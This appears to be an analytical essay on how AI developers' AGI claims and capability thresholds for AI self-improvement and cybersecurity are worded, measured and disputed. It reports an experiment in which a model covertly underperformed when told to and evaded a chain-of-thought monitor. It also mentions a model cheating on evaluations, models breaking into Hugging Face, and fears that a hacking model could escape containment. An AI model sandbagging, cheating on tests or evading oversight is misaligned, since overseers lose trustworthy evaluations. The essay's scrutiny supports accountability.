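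Brockman declined to say at first whether Astra qualified as AGI. "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves", he said, according to the Washington Post report that Constantin cites. He then gave his own answer, "I think we're there", which begins with "For me personally" in Horne's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

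The remark was not a slip, since Brockman had already discussed AGI with the analyst Ben Thompson in an interview recorded before the launch and published the day after it (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). A Chinese summary of the interview by 卜 (Bu Shuqing), *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, reports his view that the previous model, Astra or the next one would meet most people's standard for AGI, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun.

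OpenAI itself did not call Astra AGI. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and used "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. Some coverage did not clearly separate Brockman's view from the company's. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and quoted the Charter's definition. Axios attributed the welcome to OpenAI in its headline, though the article made clear that Brockman was giving his personal belief.

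Days before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to a news report reposted in AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. He had already told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", in an interview covered by Newsio (2025). Yet in his April 2026 principles he restated that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

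The result suited OpenAI, which got headlines about the arrival of AGI without defending the claim as a company. Brockman's conduct also partly fits the pattern of strategic ambiguity described earlier, because he offered the strong reading to the press and retreated to a "spiritual concept" when asked about a formal declaration. However, he openly said the view was his own, and two executives of one company can sincerely disagree about a badly defined word. Within days he also used the phrase "AGI era" again while urging seriousness and deliberation about the coming years, in a comment on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The evidence does not show that anyone planned the ambiguity.

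### Why the claim triggered nothing

Brockman's statements had no known effect on any obligation. There is no public sign that the expert panel met or that OpenAI offered to assist a rival. Astra's extra safeguards came from the finding OpenAI had announced about its cyber capabilities two days before the briefing. Brockman's claim may have triggered nothing for any of three reasons, some more important than others.

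The claim was a personal one rather than a formal declaration by OpenAI. That difference would have been decisive under the October 2025 contract, which required both a declaration by OpenAI and the panel's agreement. By September 2026 it made little practical difference, because even a formal declaration would apparently have triggered nothing in the contract.

No money or rights changed hands because the clause had lapsed. The blog techtrenches.dev counts 129 days between the amended deal and the welcome to the AGI era, and presents the change as a matter of money. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI's incentives before April were mixed. A verified declaration would have freed it from sharing revenue with Microsoft, so the old clause gave it a reason to claim AGI as well as a reason to be careful. The amendment removed both reasons. It also let OpenAI sell through other cloud providers,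 which is a sufficient commercial motive for the change even if OpenAI had no plan to announce AGI.

The claim had no effect on safeguards because none of the capability thresholds in the three areas that OpenAI's safety framework tracks mention AGI. Even while the Microsoft clause was in force, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI's full board would not in itself have required any new safeguards.

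There are good reasons to keep AGI out of the thresholds. A model could outperform people at most paid work and still be little help to someone building a weapon. Conversely, Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity without OpenAI calling it AGI. If safeguards depended on the word, any dispute about its definition would also be a dispute about whether the safeguards were required. The agreement with the California Attorney General also avoids the problem. It confirms that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the risk thresholds would permit it, and the committee does not have to decide whether a model is AGI before using that power.

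The Charter's promise to assist, by contrast, is a safety commitment that does depend on AGI. Curi and colleagues quote Pachocki's view, published three days after the launch, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. That is close to the danger the promise was meant to address. OpenAI's leaders responded mainly by calling for restraint across the industry.

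### Dropping the word or measuring it

In 2025, Altman argued against the term "AGI" on the grounds that rapid progress had made it harder to define. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health company Lirio, told Fortune (2025) that the term had never been useful, because its promoters drew resources away from more concrete applications. Another reason to drop the term is that a yes or no about AGI would hide how uneven a model's capabilities are. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work.

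However, OpenAI can't drop the word from its commitments as easily as from its marketing. If AGI means nothing, no rival can ever come close to building it, so the promise to assist such a rival would never take effect. OpenAI would then benefit from the vagueness of its own definition. To retire the term fairly, OpenAI would have to replace it in each commitment with a condition at least as demanding.

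The alternative is to define AGI in a way that people can measure. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Their performance levels compare the system with skilled adults:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
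- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A "Competent AGI" would reach the second level on most cognitive tasks, and the paper rated the chatbots of 2023 only as Emerging. Brockman could have used this scale to say which level he thought Astra had reached and on what range of tasks. Reviewers would still need an agreed list of tasks to check his claim, which the paper did not supply.

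*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a usable test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a theory of human intelligence, it divides cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both did very badly at storing new long-term memories.

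A total like this can mislead if a contract depends on it. A model that is perfect in nine areas but can't form lasting memories gets the same 90 per cent total as a model that scores 90 in every area. The first may never learn the habits of a particular workplace, while the second might learn them quite well. Requiring a minimum score in each area would distinguish the two. Neither framework directly measures the Charter's "economically valuable work". OpenAI has its own test of economic work, but techtrenches.dev points out that the company left it out of the Astra launch materials. The omission is not strong evidence of anything, but the results would have been more relevant to the Charter's definition than most of those OpenAI published.

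A model can also get a near-perfect score on a fixed test without settling whether it is AGI. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's launch post gives Astra a score of 99.9 per cent, while Franzen reports 98.6. He cautions that OpenAI used its own software setup around the model, which makes comparisons with other models difficult. In August, NVIDIA had reported 100 per cent on the test's public set with its own system, evidence that the software around a model can account for much of a score. Brockman had Astra's result when he briefed reporters, but still left them to decide whether the model was AGI.

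Even a perfect measure of AGI would leave parts of the Charter's promise open, since people would still have to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. The Microsoft agreement of October 2025 partly addressed the ambiguity by giving an independent panel the final say on what counted as AGI. The panel would have been more useful if the companies had published its standard and its members. They apparently abolished its role within six months, before it had ruled on anything.

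## Claims about AI that does AI research

No capability threshold mentions AGI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI R&D, meaning AI that does the work of AI research and development. OpenAI's framework calls this AI self-improvement. Developers also discuss this ability in public, so outsiders can compare a company's announcements about it with the company's formal findings. In the clearest case, OpenAI reported on September 3, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had not reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, then announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern". Both statements can be true, but OpenAI did not publish the numbers needed to check whether they are.

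### OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. Because this baseline is fixed, all the help that researchers have gained from AI since 2024 counts towards the threshold, so a model only slightly better than its predecessor could cross it. The threshold also describes how much a workforce gains, which depends on the staff, their tools and their computing power as well as on the model.

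OpenAI's framework defines Critical as fully automated AI R&D. One sign of it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A critique of the framework, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defined "generational improvement" or "several months".

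The only safeguard the framework's table lists for High is a set of security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, whereas at Critical OpenAI must halt further development. The company treats High mainly as an early warning. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

### The finding on Astra

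OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives its formal finding on AI self-improvement in one sentence: Astra "does not reach our High threshold". The evidence comes from five automated tests. OpenAI introduced them with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because models were close to the maximum score on one older test and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

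| Test | What the model has to do | What OpenAI wrote about Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research | 78.05 per cent, below the indicative threshold for High |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Strong performance |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one GPU | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but no proof of skill at full-scale training |
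| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a raw small model into a more capable one in five hours | A chart without comment |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | A chart without comment |

Only the debugging result comes with a statement about a threshold. Experienced researchers needed hours to days to fix the original bugs. The test also includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05 per cent (32 out of 41). OpenAI considered this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but noted that models still solved only some of the difficult tasks.

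The card's text does not give the value of the indicative threshold. If the test counts whole bugs, the next possible score above Astra's is 33 out of 41, or 80.5 per cent, so Astra may have fallen short by one to nine bugs. On a test this small, a difference of one or two bugs could be due to chance.

OpenAI was more open about biology than about self-improvement. It published the indicative threshold for each of its four tests of High capability in biology, three of them set at the level of an expert in the 80th percentile, and gave Astra's score next to each. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI classified it as High as a precaution. Readers can follow that reasoning and disagree with it. Nobody outside the company can do this for self-improvement, although publishing a pass mark for a debugging test seems unlikely to help an attacker.

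On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix that describes Astra's debugging result as below the *Critical* threshold. A score too low for High is presumably too low for Critical, so the two descriptions are compatible. The change looks more like a drafting slip than a new position, because elsewhere in the appendix OpenAI still judged two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, against High. Published numbers would have shown which threshold OpenAI meant.

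A low score is also informative only if the model tried. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly underperform on a software-engineering test, an older one that OpenAI had used to measure self-improvement. A monitor that read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, caught none of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance from this monitor when told to. It is not evidence that Astra held back on the five self-improvement tests, but it weakens any finding of "not reached" that rests on scores alone.

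Outside testing has addressed the Critical threshold more than the High threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR normally estimates the longest task a model can complete on its own, measured by how long the task would take a human. After discarding the attempts in which Sol had cheated, METR estimated 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. It did not consider this measurement robust, and relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

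### The automated research intern

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's goal of creating an automated research intern in a livestream in October 2025. He called it plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the earlier goal "according to our measurements".

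OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It didn't specify which measurement it used to decide whether it had met the goal, or what result would have counted as missing it. The definition contains no success rate, so a system that completed such tasks one time in three might satisfy it just as well as one that almost never failed.

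The post's evidence is about how OpenAI's researchers work with coding agents, programs that use a model to write and run code over many steps. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful cases on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Staff ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

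That plausibly describes an intern who is useful for a few hours at a time and whose work needs checking. The part of the definition about tasks lasting a few days has less support, because the intervention figure OpenAI discusses covers tasks of at most one working day.

In July, OpenAI made a claim about automated AI research that one of its employees later narrowed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company reported that Sol had carried out Luna's post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's skills and behaviour, from a "fairly under-specified prompt". Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the presentation that "the automated researcher is pretty close". Another employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted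 it for a smaller model and run the job. Liu still thought this was a huge deal, because it would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two more weeks. His account is easier to assess than the original claim.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays measures

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. The company calculated this figure by dividing the total hours its agents had run by eight, so agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday. One agent running around the clock for each member of staff would produce a figure of 3.0.

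The figure measures running time, which can be a poor guide to how much work gets done. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full agent-workday, while one that takes 20 minutes to finish a job that would take a person all day adds about a twenty-fourth of an agent-workday. OpenAI's records also miss some agent use, and its count of "researchers" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

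Press coverage lost some of these distinctions. Kahn (2026) opened the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by reporting that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of "research output" for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI had written "effort", which Kahn quoted further down. The mistake is easy to make because the unit is a workday, which normally means a day of somebody's work. OpenAI warned readers that its metrics were hard to interpret and that research as a whole would probably speed up by less than they suggested. It also published the intervention rate, which a company trying to mislead would have had little reason to do.

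### Whether the two statements conflict

The simplest way to reconcile them is by seniority. An intern can run an experiment someone else designed. A very good mid-career engineer can also take a vague request, choose an approach, and notice when the experiment is testing the wrong thing. OpenAI's agents needed frequent intervention and did almost no planning, which puts them closer to the intern. The threshold also refers to *every* researcher, but agent use was very uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

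The statements also have different subjects. The finding is about one model, Astra. The intern is a "system", and OpenAI did not say which model or models it runs on.

There is a reasonable case on the other side. High is defined by the impact on researchers, which none of the five tests measures. The data on agent use come closer to measuring it. The average researcher uses 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday. If an hour of agent time were worth about a third of an hour of a mid-career engineer's, that researcher would already have the equivalent of one such engineer working eight hours a day as an assistant. The true rate could be far higher or lower. Agents write code faster than people do, but their failed runs are worth nothing, and supervising them takes up researchers' own time.

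Other details support the same conclusion. At $600 a day, the typical researcher's agent use comes to $150,000 over 250 working days, which is comparable to an engineer's salary, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. If Liu's estimate is right, Sol saved about four weeks of skilled labour on Luna, which is the kind of help a good research engineer provides. But this is only one example, and OpenAI chose it for a launch. OpenAI had restricted work on Astra from 7 August, so much of the activity it measured up to mid-August probably ran on older models. If those models had brought researchers close to the High threshold, Astra should have brought them closer.

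The intern claim on its own is therefore consistent with the finding. The figures on agent use are harder to reconcile with it, though the high rate of intervention suggests that most researchers did not yet have the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer. Deciding the question would require an estimate of how much more research OpenAI's staff complete than they would with their 2024 tools. OpenAI gave no such estimate in its account of the tests or in the post, even though that comparison defines its threshold.

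### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI had little reason to avoid a High finding for Astra. The model was already rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and the framework requires the High security standard for those ratings too. In terms of the Heron calculation, the extra cost of safeguards, *C*, was close to zero. The company might still have disliked the publicity, because its framework describes High as a sign that "AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate", but three days after the finding it volunteered that AI tools seemed to be "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

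OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, ten weeks after the intern claim. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. The safeguards part of the card now has a section on threats from self-improvement, which Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews along with the rest of the card. The High rating counts against the idea that OpenAI meant to keep its models officially below the threshold. It also suggests that the first Astra was not far below it in September.

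The stakes will be higher for OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A superhuman research-scientist agent is one sign of the Critical threshold, at which the company has to halt development. The system OpenAI describes would work under human supervision and might be no better than a competent person, so it could fall short of superhuman. Yet if it matched a competent researcher, ran continuously and was deployed in thousands of copies, it could count as superhuman on some readings. OpenAI would then want to announce the achievement but have a strong reason not to call it Critical.

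Willison (2026) suggested that RSI, short for recursive self-improvement, is OpenAI's "new AGI", and noted that the company never spelled out the abbreviation in its post of 6 September. The comparison is only partly fair, because AGI is not part of OpenAI's thresholds, whereas the framework equates RSI with fully automated AI R&D and makes it the Critical level. If OpenAI announced that it had achieved full RSI, the company would find it hard to explain why it had not also found a model to be Critical.

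Even a strict restriction may hold a developer back less than it seems to. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. This may be acceptable for a cyber threshold, since the restricted model is the dangerous one. With self-improvement, the danger is the pace of research, which might not slow much if the computing power moves to another model.

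### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main threshold for AI R&D was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this with a much higher bar, roughly whether AI could double the pace of AI progress. The earlier threshold already differed from OpenAI's High threshold. A model can be an excellent assistant to a researcher without being able to replace even a junior one, so the same model could be above OpenAI's threshold and below Anthropic's.

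In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model did so well on most of the company's automated AI R&D tests that they could no longer show that it was below the entry-level threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that three months of work on the surrounding tools would turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The respondents also estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

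Taken at face value, the median answer of a 100 per cent productivity gain is roughly equivalent to giving each researcher an extra colleague. That might well have met OpenAI's definition of High, while the same model was below Anthropic's threshold according to the answers about replacement. However, people can badly misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower, though they were using much weaker models.

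The survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April was less clear-cut. One of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after follow-up discussions, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it held none this time. Staff estimated their average productivity gain at about fourfold. Anthropic still judged that the model was below the new threshold, partly because computing power and other bottlenecks prevent research from speeding up as much as individual researchers do. It said it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

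Staff who answer surveys about a model know the work, have used the model for weeks, and can notice weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. But they work for the company whose model they are judging, and there are few of them. If 15 per cent of Anthropic's researchers had thought Opus 4.6 could become a replacement, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 7 per cent of the time. Follow-up conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but if a company holds them only with people who gave high answers, they can only lower the result.

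Anthropic had already decided to write the sabotage risk report that the entry-level threshold required, without waiting for a definite finding that a model had crossed it. This form of precautionary classification made the February survey less important, and Anthropic avoided little work by using it.

Anthropic's public statements have been bolder. The Decoder reports that in early June 2026 the company stressed that nobody had achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. But the company warned that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that humans made a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

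That percentage seems hard to reconcile with a model that few staff thought could replace a junior colleague, but this depends on what counts as a decision. People might make only five of a project's 100 decisions, but those five could include which project to pursue, when to abandon it and whether to trust the result. The percentage would then be accurate but misleading about who was in charge. Claude may also have improved between the spring surveys and June. Unlike a typical boast, the statement came with a warning, and Engadget reports that Anthropic has called on the industry to slow down so that AI does not develop its own successor. Such a warning can still advertise the model, but a company that wanted only publicity would have little need to ask for a slowdown.

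### Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research. A model would reach the first if its use had substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It would reach the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had reached neither.

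Google DeepMind's best-known claim in this area is unusually specific. In May 2025, the company announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, had made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent. Readers can see that this is far short of the doubling in the threshold.

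## How the wording of a threshold leaves room for dispute

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework no longer gives a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of its first threshold for AI research. It refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number, so two honest people could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. The thresholds for cyberattacks contain many phrases like this. In February 2026, an unclear passage in OpenAI's framework led to a public dispute about whether the company had broken its own rules.

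### The cyber thresholds side by side

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. It can build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the defenders don't know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with tools but no human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

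Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what the attackers would otherwise have. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three companies' wording, notes that Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold and dropped the category in February 2026.

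| Source of latitude | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree words | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" | "many", "hardened", "critical" | "sufficient", "high impact", "severe scale" |
| Baseline | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date | None | A world without generative AI |
| Attacker | Not named | The model acts alone | Not named |
| Success rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
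| "And" or "or" | Either of two routes, introduced by "including" | Either of two routes, one with several conditions | One combined condition |

Words of degree are the most obvious source of dispute. A "reasonably hardened" target could be a bank with a full-time security team or a small firm that installs its updates. "Many" systems could be five or 500. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help to a novice. Evaluators could disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help if it doubles a novice's chance of completing a difficult procedure from 2 to 4 per cent, because the novice would still fail 96 per cent of the time.

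A degree word can also decide whether a developer has to test a model again. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "meaningful new capabilities" and material increases in performance. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the group questioned Google, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run more. Under version 3.1 of the framework, a large improvement requires a full reassessment only if Google DeepMind believes it could undermine the company's earlier case for accepting the risk.

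If a threshold does not specify a baseline, each model in a series can stay below it even when their combined effect is large. Suppose that finding a usable flaw took an attacker 100 hours before AI, and that three successive models cut this to 60, 35 and 20 hours. Each model cuts the remaining time by only about 40 per cent. If "existing bottlenecks" means those present at a model's release, OpenAI could argue that none of the three removed one, even though together they cut the time by 80 per cent. OpenAI avoided this problem in biology by comparing models with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind avoids it in a footnote that sets the baseline at a world without generative AI.

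The choice of attacker matters because a model can greatly expand what a lone criminal can do while adding nothing to what a state agency can already do. OpenAI specifies a "novice" in its High threshold for biology, and Google DeepMind specifies "low to medium resourced actors" in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither company specifies an attacker in its cyber threshold.

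The word "can" also leaves open how often a model has to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of a coding model on simulated networks, in which one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. A model with a 10 per cent chance per attempt would pass 81 per cent of the time. Requiring only one success is sensible if attackers can keep trying, but less so if a failed attempt alerts the defenders. On another test in the same card, OpenAI measured single attempts to see how consistent the model was.

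### "And", "or" and "all"

OpenAI's wording lets a model reach High by either of two routes, but its tests come closer to requiring both. OpenAI reviewed past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It therefore treated strong results on tests of all three as necessary but not sufficient for High. The earlier GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High because it wasn't consistent enough.

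Whether a model must pass every test or only one can make a large difference. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass at least one of them 97 per cent of the time but all three only 34 per cent of the time. OpenAI had a good reason for its stricter rule, since it drew the skills from real incidents, but nobody could have learned the rule from the threshold itself.

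In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, several safety advocates thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on "a plain reading", but said the threshold's phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The models had used previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI could argue that the threshold required more serious ones, such as flaws that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached Critical, and said it was conducting a review.

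Under a literal reading of OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and missed all the minor ones would not qualify, which OpenAI can hardly have intended. The reference to severity levels makes more sense if it means "up to the most severe". When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached Critical, it summarized the threshold without mentioning severity levels and changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". The summary didn't amend the threshold, but both changes make it sound easier to reach. OpenAI gained nothing from that, because it was declaring its own model Critical.

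### Measuring ability or expected harm

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm is likely to follow. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's threshold cover roughly the same danger, but point out that a model could meet High without meeting the other. They calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack as

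expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm that AI adds is this figure with the model minus the figure without it. The table below uses invented numbers to apply the formula to Heron, the imaginary model from earlier. Heron can attack well-defended company networks by itself. A second imaginary model can only write convincing fraudulent emails, but criminals use it to make ten times as many attempts. Each successful attack costs $5 million.

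| Situation | Attempts per year | Success rate | Total harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 10,000 | 2% | $1 billion | – |
| Heron | 15,000 | 3% | $2.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Heron, with better defences | 15,000 | 2% | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Email model | 100,000 | 2% | $10 billion | $9 billion |

Heron meets OpenAI's High threshold in both rows, because its abilities are the same in each. Whether it meets a threshold based on expected harm depends on how much harm counts as "severe". If severe means $1 billion a year, Heron exceeds the threshold until defences improve, then falls below it without any change to the model. If severe means hundreds of billions, as in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, Heron is far below it. The email model does more damage than Heron but fits neither of the routes to High that OpenAI names. OpenAI could still rate it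 High, because the word "including" implies that there are other routes.

How a developer releases a model also affects expected harm. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that equals 1 for access through a public service, is below 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model. With a factor of 0.2, Heron's added harm would fall from $1.25 billion to $0.25 billion. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the danger "absent mitigation measures", so limited access should count later, when the company judges its safeguards. A developer that also counted limited access when checking the threshold would count the same precaution twice.

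Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about, but outsiders would find it very hard to check. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Heron's $1.25 billion would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's forecast, whereas they could test a claim about ability if they had access to the model.

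### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed all three cyber tests. The classification was precautionary and committed OpenAI to extra safeguards.

OpenAI's table of thresholds describes the risks in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use of the model inside the company. The table does not list this requirement for High in biology or self-improvement. OpenAI was concerned that a model skilled at hacking could escape the systems that monitor and contain it. In the risk column, it wrote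 that this danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack. It did not repeat that condition in the safeguards column.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had already defended itself in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy. The disagreement had legal implications because SB 53, the California law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks, had taken effect in January.

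The text of the framework favours the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column makes the requirement conditional on large-scale internal deployment, but not on autonomy. An appendix also lists the model's inability to act autonomously among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that it has met the requirement. If a model without autonomy were exempt from the start, OpenAI would have had little reason to include that argument. On this reading, OpenAI may rely on a model's lack of autonomy, but must demonstrate it in a Safeguards Report.

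OpenAI's reading fits the purpose better. If the danger arises only when a model is both skilled at hacking and highly autonomous, there is less reason to guard against it in a model that is only skilled at hacking. A separate table in the framework also gives OpenAI some support. It covers capabilities that the company is still studying, and each row lists potential responses to one of them. In the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that any model with High or Critical capabilities needs a misalignment safeguards report. Read alone, that sentence would cover even a model rated High only in biology. But the response in another row refers to "the discovered capability", so OpenAI can argue that the autonomy row applies only to models that have shown autonomy.

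Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. However, in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability but added "probably". The stricter reading is more natural, but OpenAI did not invent the uncertainty in February to excuse itself.

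### How OpenAI measured long-range autonomy

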